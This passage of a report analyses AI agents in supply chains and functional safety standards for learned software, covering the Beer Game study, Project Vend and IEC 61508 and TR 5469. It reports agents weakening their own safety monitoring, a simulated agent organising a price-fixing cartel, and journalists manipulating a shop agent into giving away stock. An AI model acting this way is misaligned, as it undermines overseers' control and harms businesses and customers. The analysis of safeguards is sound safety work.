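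Five weeks' stock would cost £100 million a year and prevent a loss of £540 million, so it too would be worth holding only if it were needed at least once every five or six years. One-day interruptions to supply may well be that common, as Toyota had two in 18 months, but five-week interruptions are not. Even a full warehouse would have done little for JLR while its own systems were off. A sensible compromise is therefore to hold a day or two's stock of the parts that are hardest to replace, rather than weeks' stock of everything.

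### Restarting in order

JLR described its restart as "controlled" and "phased", and took more than five weeks to get from limited production back to normal. Much of that time is unavoidable. Computer staff have to be sure a backup is clean before they restore it, or they may let the attackers back in. The stock records will also be wrong if lorries arrived or workers moved parts after the systems went down, so somebody has to count the parts.

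Orders should then go out gradually. If the software sent suppliers five weeks of delayed orders at once, they would hire staff and buy material for a surge that would soon end, which is how a bullwhip effect starts.

JLR protected itself by switching off its systems, but in a lights-out plant this could also cut off the people who monitor the machines remotely and can stop them. The machines would need controls that don't depend on the company network, so that they can reach a safe state by themselves when the connection drops. An abrupt stop could also leave half-cut parts in fixtures and robot arms stretched across a cell, much like the arm that Wanda Holbrook went in to free. People would have to inspect and lock out each affected cell before clearing it, so restarting the factory could require more people on site than running it.

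## AI agents running a simulated supply chain

Toyota's plants stopped because their ordering software stopped working, but ordering software can also do damage while running normally, by ordering the wrong amounts. An AI agent may also place different orders when it faces the same situation twice. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models run a simulated supply chain of four firms. The best agents ran up costs that were on average up to 80% lower than those of student teams playing the same game, but identical runs of the same agents produced very different costs.

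The AI decided only the size of each order. Conventional software moved the goods, kept the stock records and added up the costs.

### How four extra cases become sixty-four

The simulation is the Beer Game, a teaching exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain. Each week, the factory decides how many cases of beer to brew, and every other player decides how many to order from the next player up. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. An order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the delivery takes two more. Each case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs 1.00.

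Customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. Suppose every player follows a sensible rule from the mathematical model in Long and colleagues' appendix. After receiving each order, the player moves its forecast a quarter of the way towards the size of that order. It then orders enough to bring its stock and incoming deliveries, minus anything it owes, up to four weeks of forecast demand. Four weeks is reasonable because a delivery takes three weeks and the player orders once a week.

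When demand rises to 8, the retailer's forecast goes from 4 to 5 and its stock target from 16 to 20. It orders 12 cases, 8 to replace those it sold and 4 to reach the new target. The wholesaler, which sees only the order for 12, raises its forecast from 4 to 6 and its target from 16 to 24, so it orders 12 + 8 = 20 cases. By the same arithmetic, the distributor orders 36 and the factory brews 68.

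| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory brews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 11 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 36 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 24 | 68 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 36 |
| 11 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| 14 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

In an example of the bullwhip effect, customers wanted 4 extra cases a week, and the factory responded by brewing 64 extra in one week. Five weeks later it brewed 2, although customers were still buying 8.

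Nobody in this run panicked or made a mistake. Real supply chains have further causes, such as firms batching their orders, stocking up when prices fall, or exaggerating their needs when a supplier is rationing. People also tend to forget about goods already on the way and order them again.

### Costs compared with students

The 80% figure comes from a 20-week version of the game. The best agents, which had a spending limit and live data on customer demand, averaged 652 in costs, compared with 3,207 for 11 student teams at Georgia Tech. Long and colleagues attribute this result to Qwen-3 4B, a small open-weight model, but they label the model Qwen2.5 3B in their detailed results.

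Four teams with very high costs pull up the students' average. The median team's costs were 1,735, and the best agents' were 62% lower. GPT-5 mini, a small model from OpenAI, had costs of 2,142 without any extra help, which is 33% below the students' average but higher than 7 of the 11 teams. The researchers had already excluded a twelfth team, whose costs reached 208,920.

To measure reliability, Long and colleagues ran a 25-week game 30 times with each model, using the same demand, rules and instructions each time. The table shows the results for the models without extra help.

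| Model | Average cost | Most expensive run | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

GPT-5 mini's worst run cost 2.2 times its average. Long and colleagues say in their text that variation ranged from 26% to 45%, but their table lists 52% for Llama.

The comparison with human teams is weaker for the longer game because only six teams' results count. Long and colleagues report an average cost of 6,739 for these teams, but the six costs they list average 6,239. The median team's cost was about 3,530, lower than the average for either GPT-5 mini or Llama. Qwen's average was almost the same as the best team's cost.

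The student teams varied even more than the agents, with a standard deviation of about 90% of their average in both versions of the game. But each team was a different group of people. A company can learn which of its planners are good, but it can't pick out good copies of an agent, because a copy that does well in one run may do badly in the next.

### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect compares weeks within one run. Long and colleagues define a second effect, agent bullwhip, by comparing the same week across many runs. For a given player and week, they calculate

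Ψ = (variance of this player's orders across runs) / (variance of the orders of the next player down across runs)

If Ψ is above 1, the variation between runs grows as orders move up the chain. Suppose that in week 15 of three runs the wholesaler orders 6, 8 and 10 cases, and the distributor orders 2, 8 and 14. Both sets of orders average 8, but their variances are 2.7 and 24, so Ψ is 9.

With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders differed little between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences also grew from week to week, even though the agents got feedback on their costs throughout. An unusually large order in week 5 changes the stock, shortages and deliveries that the agents see in week 8, so two runs that begin almost identically become less alike.

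Long and colleagues separate the causes with a standard identity, the law of total variance:

total variance of an order = variance of its average between demand patterns + average variance within one demand pattern

The first term comes from customers and the second from the agents. For example, suppose the factory's orders average 6 cases when demand is weak and 10 when it is strong, and weak and strong demand are equally likely. This difference contributes a variance of 4. If orders also have a variance of 9 when demand is the same, the total is 13, and the agents cause more than two-thirds of it.

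The researchers then had customers buy 4 cases every week, so customer demand could not cause differences between runs. The orders still differed, and the differences were larger further up the chain.

In their mathematical model, small random errors in each agent's stock target can cause large swings in the factory's orders, even if demand never changes. With the ordering rule from the worked run and errors with a standard deviation of one case, the standard deviation of orders is 1.4 cases for the retailer and at least 13.7 for the factory. The model is simplified and allows negative orders, so the exact figures would not hold in a real chain.

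Companies usually fight the bullwhip effect with steadier forecasts and shared sales data. These mainly reduce the variation that comes from customers, so they could leave the variation that AI agents add by ordering inconsistently. In the same model, if forecasts hardly move, each firm passes on the variation in the orders it receives almost unchanged. It still adds its own inconsistency, and the factory's orders end up with a standard deviation of about 2.8 cases.

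### Why voting did not help

A common remedy for an erratic language model is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for each order, but the orders still varied between runs and some were still extreme. Using the median answer instead gave similar results.

Voting works well when a model usually answers correctly, but badly when its answers are split almost evenly. Suppose 52% of an agent's answers are to order 8 cases and 48% are to order 20, because it only sometimes accounts for goods in transit. A vote among 100 answers will still come out at 20 about a third of the time, and every player further up the supply chain then has to respond to the extra 12 cases.

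Long and colleagues conclude that the agents lack a stable policy for managing stock, so collecting more of their answers mostly repeats the same errors. The same reasoning applies to a factory that uses several copies of one model to check each other's work.

### Spending limits, selected information and training

A spending limit was the simplest remedy that worked. In the 20-week game it cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 41% for Llama and 3% for Qwen. An agent that has run out of beer can't place a huge order it can't afford, so the firms above it never see a false surge in demand. In the 25-week game, limiting spending to twice total customer demand halved Qwen's variation between runs.

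More information did not always help. The researchers added a coordinating agent that could see the whole chain but made no decisions. When it told every player what customers had bought that week, costs fell by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied helped the older GPT-4o mini a great deal, but newer models did better with the current week's figure alone. Telling the agents about stock levels and goods in transit often made the bullwhip effect worse, although people usually benefit from this information.

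The wording of the instructions also affected costs. When Long and colleagues replaced the instruction to minimise total costs with a more specific one about shortages and stock, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. They call the effect on newer models negligible, but in their detailed results the Qwen model's average costs rose by 70%. A company that changes an agent's instructions should probably test them as carefully as new software.

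The largest improvement came from reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that has the agents play a batch of simulated games and compares the results. Suppose a retailer's costs from week 10 onwards are 100, 120, 140 and 160 in four games. The average is 130 and the standard deviation is about 22, so the week-10 order scores +1.3 in the cheapest game and −1.3 in the most expensive. Training then makes orders like the first more likely and orders like the last less likely. The practice games used random demand, so the agents had not practised on the sudden rise from 4 to 8 in the test.

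| Qwen-3 4B over 25 weeks | Average cost | Most expensive run | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Spending limit only | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Joint training only | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The trained agents were the cheapest, but a single fixed rule reduced relative variation just as much. Adding the limit to the trained agents helped only slightly more.

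Training worked only when the four players learned together. When the researchers trained a separate model for each player on that player's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Long and colleagues blame the lack of system-wide cost data. But the best version of joint training also scored each player on its own later costs, so the more important difference may be that joint training pooled all four players' experience in one model.

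Either explanation is a problem for real supply chains, because the separate companies in them would have to share commercially sensitive data. The companies would also all end up with the same model, so a situation it handles badly would affect the whole chain at once, which would be another common-cause failure.

*Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues, 2024) proposes that separate firms coordinate by having their agents negotiate quantities with their neighbours in the chain in ordinary language. Earlier software agents needed agreed message formats and specialist staff, which small firms couldn't afford. A language model can also negotiate with a person at a company that has no agent.

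### What the game leaves out

The Beer Game has one product, one supplier for each firm and fixed delivery times. No supplier goes bankrupt and the factory never runs out of ingredients. A car plant orders thousands of parts, and a shortage of any one can stop the line. The simulation could understate the harm that inconsistent orders would do to a real company. It could also overstate the harm, because real firms can call each other when an order looks odd.

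Using students is probably a smaller weakness, since Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which students and experienced managers performed similarly. The lack of a comparison with ordinary inventory software is more serious, because beating students in a game designed to cause mistakes doesn't show that an AI agent is better than the software a company already has. Even a one-line rule that passes on each incoming order unchanged would produce no bullwhip, though it would never rebuild the stock lost when demand rose.

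The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The simulated supply chain's costs were 70% lower with GPT-5 mini than with GPT-4o mini, so today's best models might do much better. They might also be more consistent, but lower costs don't guarantee that. Costs with Llama 4 Maverick were 82% lower than with its predecessor, yet it was the least consistent model in the 25-week test.

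### Does it help to have a person involved?

Trumpler and colleagues used a shorter, ten-week Beer Game to test how much an agent's independence matters. They wrote five versions of its instructions.

| Level | The person's role | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | In charge | Act only with the person's instruction or approval |
| L2 | Collaborator | Plan and decide jointly with the person |
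| L3 | Consultant | Take the lead, but ask for expertise and preferences |
| L4 | Approver | Ask only when it is stuck or the action is risky |
| L5 | Observer | Work alone while the person watches |

The researchers then scored how independently each agent behaved, using the share of tasks it set for itself and the share it completed without consulting anyone. Across 240 runs, more independence went with lower costs for the distributor and slightly higher costs for the retailer. The effects for the factory and the wholesaler were too uncertain to interpret. The retailer filled only 29% of demand on average, although its instructions set a target of 95%. Some of that shortage was unavoidable, because the starting stock ran out in week 3 and the first order took four weeks to arrive.

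The scores clustered near the independent end of the scale, averaging 0.83 out of 1. This suggests that telling an agent to consult people is a weak way to make it do so.

The experiment can't show whether human approval improves decisions, because the "person" was a program that approved every request. This made the runs comparable, but it meant that no person could catch a mistake. A busy manager may behave similarly, approving requests without checking them.

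### Project Vend and its successors

In a field test, customers can lie to the agent. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a version of the language model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic described the shop in the first phase as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, found suppliers and set the prices, but it lost money.

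In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, the agent used newer models, ran machines in three cities and mostly stopped making weekly losses. Anthropic says that making the agent follow procedures was among the most effective changes. The agent had to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which raised its prices and made its promises more realistic. It could also always see what it had paid for each item.

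A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped much less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It also approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and so shared many of the same blind spots. A supervisor built from the same model therefore isn't an independent check, which is the same weakness that voting has.

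People still did a lot of the work. They stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals. They also approved purchases, because Anthropic had not given the shopkeeper a way to pay. The agents were about to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

The Wall Street Journal's newsroom tested the shop with a weaker safeguard. According to a Journal reporter's account, published in Hebrew by the Israeli newspaper Globes, people at first approved every order. Later the agent could spend up to $80 per purchase without approval, from a starting budget of $1,000. Journalists persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought "for marketing", and it lost more than $1,000. A PlayStation 5 costs far more than $80, so presumably a person approved that purchase or someone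 had relaxed the limit.

These customers were trying to break the system, so the losses are better evidence of how an agent would deal with dishonest suppliers, or with a supplier's own agent that is trying to get the best price. They provide little evidence of how it would deal with honest suppliers.

Andon Labs has since opened real shops. *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (Bloomberg, 2026) describes one in San Francisco. The agent there hired two people, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). At a café in Stockholm, the agent ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove, according to an Andon Labs account that Willison (2026) quotes. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

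The café's agent later made the opposite mistake. The Vietnamese news site Kenh14 (2026) reports that the agent stopped ordering fresh food after noticing unsold pastries going to waste in the summer. By November, with a newer OpenAI model in charge, the display case was empty, lunchtime customers were walking out and the café was still not profitable.

### Fixed limits and what gets past them

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the more freedom an agent has, the more fixed structure it needs around it. The paper proposes a design but doesn't test it. The spending limits in the Beer Game study, which Simchi-Levi also worked on, support its main idea.

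Dai and colleagues distinguish instructions from constraints. A spending limit of $500 written into an agent's prompt is an instruction, which the agent may fail to follow. The limit becomes a constraint if a program between the agent and the ordering system rejects any order above $500. The agent can then only propose orders, much as the AI at the ENEOS column can only choose valve settings within rule-based limits.

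Dai and colleagues would use different safeguards as agents gain autonomy. At low autonomy, conventional optimisation software can solve the planning problem. At medium autonomy, that software limits and audits the agent's decisions. At high autonomy, engineers have to design the whole system the agents work in, including their incentives and the rules for monitoring them. For each property that makes a system trustworthy, such as being able to recover from a mistake, Dai and colleagues want a measurable warning signal, a response decided in advance and a named owner. In the Beer Game, the signal might be an order more than twice the recent average, and the response could be to repeat last week's order while a planner investigates. Blocking the order without replacing it would be risky, since Toyota's plants stopped within a day when orders stopped.

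The limit is difficult to set because a real company doesn't know future demand. If no player in the worked run could order more than 16 cases a week, twice what customers buy, the factory would never have brewed 68. But if demand really rose to 20 cases a week, the same limit would leave customers four cases short every week until someone changed it. Long and colleagues could set their limit at twice total customer demand because they knew that demand in advance.

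The agent must also be unable to change the limit. In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring meant to keep them safe.

Even a well-chosen limit that the agent can't change will allow many bad decisions. An $80 limit on each purchase allows twelve purchases that use almost all of a $1,000 budget, so the company needs a limit on the total as well. Neither limit would stop an agent from giving the stock away. The 120 eggs were probably cheap enough to pass any reasonable limit, and the order for no pastries would have passed any upper limit. A minimum order would have prevented the empty display case, but someone would have had to foresee the problem to set one.

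Limits on orders also don't cover prices. In Andon Labs' simulation Vending-Bench 2, agents run competing vending machines. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel there and sent competitors to expensive suppliers. Neither action required an unusually large order. A limit at one company also wouldn't stop fifty companies' agents from placing normal-sized orders with the same supplier on the same morning.

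The strictest limit is to not let the agent buy anything. Anthropic's design for retailers' agents, published in September 2026, takes this approach. According to CNA's *Anthropic launches AI agent blueprints for retailers ahead of holiday shopping season*, the agent suggests changes to stock and prices but doesn't complete purchases. This suits a shop that places a few orders a day, but a person who had to approve thousands would soon approve everything, as the program in Trumpler and colleagues' experiment did.

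## How functional safety standards treat AI

When a mistake could injure someone, engineers have to show how rarely the safeguard will fail. IEC 61508, the main standard for doing this, covers safety systems made of electronics and software in any industry. Its committee wrote it with conventional programs in mind. Other standards adapt it to particular fields. *AI at work* (2021) lists IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 for machinery, which robot makers following ISO 10218 also use, and IEC 61511 for process plants such as refineries.

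### From a hazard to a SIL

Removing a hazard is better than guarding against it, and a safety function reduces the risk that remains. The example of the chemical reactor that overheats without cooling shows the steps, with illustrative numbers.

1. Find the hazard. If the cooling fails while the feed continues, the vessel may burst. Engineers expect the cooling to fail about once in 5 years.
2. Decide what risk is tolerable. Suppose the owner accepts at most one burst in 2,500 years.
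3. Assign a safety function. A separate system shuts the feed valve when the temperature passes a limit. To turn one burst in 5 years into one in 2,500, it may fail at most once in every 500 times that the reactor needs it.
4. Set the SIL. One failure in 500 falls within SIL 2.
5. Show that the system meets this level, despite both random hardware failures and design errors.

The reactor's safety function has to act less than once a year, so the standard grades it by the chance that it fails when needed. A light curtain in front of a robot has to act far more often, so the standard grades it by its dangerous failures per hour.

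| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit, as an average interval | Chance of failing when needed (rarely used functions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | one in 11 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | one in 114 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | one in 1,140 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | one in 11,400 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

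Engineers can calculate the effect of random hardware failures. Suppose the feed valve sticks unnoticed once in 500 years on average, and staff test it every year. A test then finds the fault after about six months on average, so the valve is out of action 0.1% of the time. If the temperature sensor adds 0.07% and the controller 0.01%, the total is 0.18%, just under the reactor's 0.2% limit.

Design errors don't fit this calculation. If a programmer types "less than" instead of "more than", the valve will stay open every time the temperature passes the limit, in every copy of the system. The standard therefore prescribes methods for preventing and finding such errors rather than requiring a failure rate for them. One method is to trace each requirement to the code that meets it. The methods become stricter as the SIL rises.

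### Why learned software fits badly

These methods assume that somebody wrote down what the program should do. With a learned model, the training data largely replaces that specification. The fullest treatment of this problem is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), which the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted word for word as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

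A specification for a person-detector might require it to recognise everyone in the robot's area. TR 5469 says this goal is hard to turn into a complete list of cases, and gives the example of a person in a wheelchair. In a factory, the list would also have to include someone crouching behind a fixture or carrying a large box. If the training images leave out one of these cases, the model may still detect the person, but engineers can't confirm this by reading the code.

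Testing can't prove that an AI vision system is safe, because there are too many possible inputs. An interlock with ten on-off inputs and no memory has 1,024 combinations, and engineers can test them all. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. Most are noise that no camera would produce, but nobody can specify exactly which ones matter.

Engineers cannot fix one fault in a learned model without risking changes to its other behavior. In a conventional program, the rules for high temperature and high pressure can be separate pieces of code, each with its own tests. But if developers add 5,000 pictures of crouching people to a detector's training data, retraining may also change how it responds to standing people, so they have to repeat every test.

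The model's accuracy can also change after installation, even if its software doesn't. A new camera, a different season's light or a repainted floor can make the images unlike those in training. Engineers call this data drift. In concept drift, the correct output for the same input changes instead. TR 5469 describes a model that determines how close an operator may safely come to a machine. If the owner speeds up the machine and the model doesn't account for the new speed, the same measured distance may no longer be safe.

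TR 5469 reports that some international standards explicitly forbid AI in safety functions, but doesn't name them. Likely candidates are the nuclear standard IEC 60880 and the aviation standard DO-178C, which *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) describes as banning AI at high integrity levels. According to the same paper, IEC 61508 advises against AI at SIL 2 and above because AI makes software harder to understand, predict and test.

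In a table of software techniques, IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended". The entry covers only AI that repairs faults in a running system, and a developer may still use the technique by justifying the choice to the safety assessor. But the standard doesn't offer another route for a neural network that carries out the safety function itself, so in practice the effect is much the same as a ban on such networks.

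### Where TR 5469 puts different uses of AI

TR 5469 sorts AI by how well engineers can check the technology and by what they use it for. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing standards, such as a linear formula whose few coefficients an engineer has checked. In Class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify extra methods for the rest. For Class III, nobody knew a sufficient set of methods when the report came out in January 2024. One product can span several classes, because the software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I while the network is Class II or III.

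The usage levels run from A1, where AI makes decisions inside a safety system, to D, where it can't affect the safety function.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions within a safety system | Detects people and stops a robot |
| A2 | Works within a safety system but doesn't make its decisions | Looks for signs that a safety sensor is failing |
| B1 | Helps develop a safety system whose resulting function decides automatically | Writes the code for an interlock |
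| B2 | Helps develop a safety system, without such decisions | Suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Sets valves on a column that has separate interlocks |
| D | Is outside the safety function and has no effect on it | Sorts product photos on an isolated computer |

At levels A1 to C, a Class I system can follow existing standards, a Class II system needs extra requirements, and a Class III system has no accepted route. The model must also stop learning before installation at these levels. At level D, the class doesn't matter and the model may continue to learn. The boundary between C and D therefore matters most to a company that wants to use an advanced model.

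An AI optimiser behind interlocks usually belongs at level C, even though it looks like level D. The technical report's example of level C is a technique that changes how often the safety system has to act. An optimiser that lets a column's liquid level swing widely will trigger the interlock more often, which gives the interlock more chances to fail.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI aid that helps operators understand a hydrogen leak, and classifies it as level D because a conventional emergency shutdown system works independently of it. The aid seems to fit level C better, because if it wrongly shows the gas drifting away, operators may wait instead of acting, and the shutdown system will have to activate more often.

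Read literally, though, level C would cover almost everything. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021) describes a laser cutter that learns how to remove finished parts from a metal sheet. It tries again when a part sticks and passes what it learns to other machines of the same type. ISO concludes that the AI adds no hazard, because guards keep people away from the cutting table. But fewer jams probably mean that people open those guards less often, so the AI does affect a safety function by reducing the demand on it. A more useful test is whether the guard would still be good enough if the AI performed as badly as it could. If so, treating the AI as level D seems reasonable.

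The person-detector is clearly level A1, and TR 5469 includes a worked example of one on a mobile warehouse robot. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the distance to everything in view. Conventional software turns the result into a 3D scene and stops the motor if anything is too close. Only the network and its distance image count as AI, and the report puts them in Class II.

It justifies this by listing topics for engineers to examine, such as what counts as a correct output, how to measure errors and when testing is complete. It doesn't give an accuracy target or a minimum number of images. The example shows that engineers know which questions to ask about the network, but not that any network meets a particular safety integrity level (SIL).

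AI that writes safety code most naturally fits level B1, though the level's definition is loosely worded. This may be the easiest of the three uses to make safe, even if the language model is Class III, because the plant runs ordinary code, like the sorting program that Liu and colleagues' agent wrote. Engineers can read that code, trace it to the requirements and, for a small interlock, test every combination of inputs. They shouldn't let the same model write both the code and the only tests, because if it misreads a requirement, the same error will probably appear in both.

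### What a record without failures can show

A long record of good operation, such as the ENEOS controller's four years, might seem to justify trusting a learned controller that can't meet the design rules.

If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). A high rate would make a clean record unlikely, so engineers can look for the rate at which the chance drops to 5%:

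e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 3/T

Four years of continuous running is 35,040 hours, so the 95% upper bound is 3/35,040, or about 0.000086 dangerous failures an hour, nearly nine times the highest rate allowed for SIL 1. The true rate could be much lower, but four years isn't long enough to show it. The bound should be even higher, because ENEOS's plant had shutdowns and the company replaced the model at least once.

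| SIL | Failure-free hours needed | One machine | 100 identical machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 2 | 3 million | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| 3 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 4 | 300 million | 34,000 years | 340 years |

A single dangerous failure raises each requirement by almost 60%, and retraining the model means starting again. The last column applies only if all 100 machines run the same version in similar conditions, and if someone would notice and report a dangerous failure on any of them.

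The ENEOS controller was not a safety function and had no SIL to meet, but its record shows why the plant needs separate safeguards. Suppose the controller creates a dangerous condition 0.000086 times an hour, or about once in 16 months, which is the highest rate consistent with its record. An independent interlock at the weakest end of SIL 2 fails once in every 100 times it is needed. With both in place, an accident would happen about once in 133 years. Demonstrating that accident rate from the controller's record alone would take 400 years of operation without a failure.

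Under IEC 61508, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours unless they design it as a safety system. Even a plant with a good operating record therefore needs interlocks strong enough to protect against a controller that fails that often.

The person-detector is a harder case because it is the safeguard. If a robot encounters two people an hour and its detector must stay within the SIL 2 limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours, the detector can miss at most one person in two million. Showing that with 95% confidence would take six million encounters without a miss. Video frames don't count separately, since 1,000 frames of one man walking past are one encounter.

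A raw count of errors could also overstate or understate the danger. Missing a person for a single frame may do no harm if the system detects them in the next, but missing them for two seconds could be fatal. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that developers have to weight errors by their importance, which is difficult with inputs as complex as images. They should then give the AI a share of the whole system's allowance for dangerous failures, as they would a sensor or a valve.

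Developers of conventional software support a high SIL claim with evidence about how they specified, wrote and checked the code, because they, too, can't run it for the centuries needed to prove the claim. A learned model mostly lacks this evidence. Even for conventional software, specialists disagree about how far operating records can help. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a 2022 message to a safety mailing list, the chair of the German committee that follows the standard reported that almost everyone agreed IEC 61508's guidance on this was inadequate, but that there was little agreement about what to add.

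### A supervisor, a backup or a second opinion

If developers can't show that a learned model is safe on its own, they can design the rest of the system to tolerate its mistakes. TR 5469 describes three ways to do this.

**A supervisor with fixed limits.** Conventional software lets the AI choose freely within a safe range and blocks anything outside it, much as the rule-based limits on the ENEOS column do. A fixed range isn't enough for something with momentum, because the machine can be within its limits and already unable to stop. Consider a driverless truck that brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Ignoring its reaction time, it can stop before an obstacle at distance d only if

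v² / (2 × 2) < d

where v is its speed. At 2 metres a second it needs 1 metre, so a supervisor that steps in at half a metre is too late. The supervisor has to lower the speed limit as the distance shrinks.

Such a rule works only if its assumptions hold. On a wet floor the truck might brake half as hard and need 2 metres to stop. If engineers set the limit for wet floors, the truck will be needlessly slow on dry ones, and TR 5469 warns that overly simple limits can cancel the benefit of using AI. The supervisor also needs its own sensor, as the ENEOS column's interlocks do.

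The larger weakness is that a supervisor can check actions but not perceptions. A simple rule can limit how fast a truck approaches an obstacle, but there is no simple rule for deciding whether a picture contains a person, which is why that task needs a neural network.

A person can also act as the supervisor, but may lack the information to do it well. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because it seems too cautious, without realising there is black ice on the road.

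**A monitor can switch the system to a simple backup.** It watches for signs that the AI is failing, then hands control to a conventional controller or cuts the power. How much safety this adds depends on the monitor. If it catches 90% of dangerous outputs, the system is only ten times safer than the AI alone. Neural networks are often confident when they are wrong, so a monitor that relies on the network's own confidence will miss some of its worst errors.

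A sensitive monitor, by contrast, can switch to the backup needlessly. If the AI makes ten decisions a second and the monitor wrongly rejects one in 1,000, it will switch 36 times an hour. The switch must also happen while the backup can still prevent an accident. If the AI has driven the truck to within half a metre of a wall at full speed, even a perfect backup controller can't stop it in time. Cutting the power works only where a standstill is a safe state, which it is not for the reactor.

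**Diverse redundancy** uses several models for the same job and compares or combines their answers. Errors that share a cause remove much of the benefit, as with Toyota's main and backup servers.

To make shared errors rarer, TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and types of AI. This helps, but some things are hard for any camera to see, such as a person lying under a grey blanket. TR 5469 also notes that images designed to fool one network often fool others with a different structure. Simulation can reveal shared failures, but only in the scenes developers thought to simulate.

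*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presents redundant models as the choice when no safe limit or simple backup is known. It seems right to prefer a limit or backup when one is known. Neither may well be known for a person-detector, but adding a laser scanner or light curtain alongside the camera is likely to improve safety more than adding a second neural network, because it senses the person in a different way and engineers already know how to certify it.

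### Safety cases for machine learning

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. IEC 61508 mostly prescribes methods, whereas developers writing a safety case have to explain why their evidence is enough. This suits machine learning, because developers can argue for a new method before any standard lists it. TR 5469 mentions an assurance case as one way to set out the overall argument for accepting a system.

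The best-known method for building such a case is AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages, which might go as follows for a detector that stops a robot.

1. Scope: state what the detector does, where it works and which hazard it controls.
2. Requirements: turn "the robot must stop before it reaches anyone" into targets for the model, such as recognising a person within 0.2 seconds, including people who are crouching or in poor light.
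3. Data: show that the pictures are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those targets.
4. Learning: explain the choice of model and how the team trained it.
5. Verification: test the model on data that its developers haven't seen.
6. Deployment: show that it still works on the real robot, with its real cameras and computer, and say how the plant will detect drift.

Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it, and the team can have to return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem. For example, if the tests show that the model misses people on ladders, the team may need to gather new pictures or narrow the scope by banning ladders from the area.

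AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the safety requirements of the whole machine as given. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, requires a safety case for the entire product and gives long lists of hazards that the case has to address, which makes known problems harder to overlook. AMLAS covers data and training in more depth, so the two would work well together. AMLAS concentrates on models trained offline from examples and fits a reinforcement-learning controller less well, because such a controller's choices determine which situations it meets next.

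Neither method sets a number for how much evidence is enough, so a weak case can look much like a strong one. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. The owner of an AI controller with a clean record could easily make the same mistake. An independent reviewer who looks for faults in the argument is better protection than a longer document.

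### The drafts of TS 22440 and the next IEC 61508

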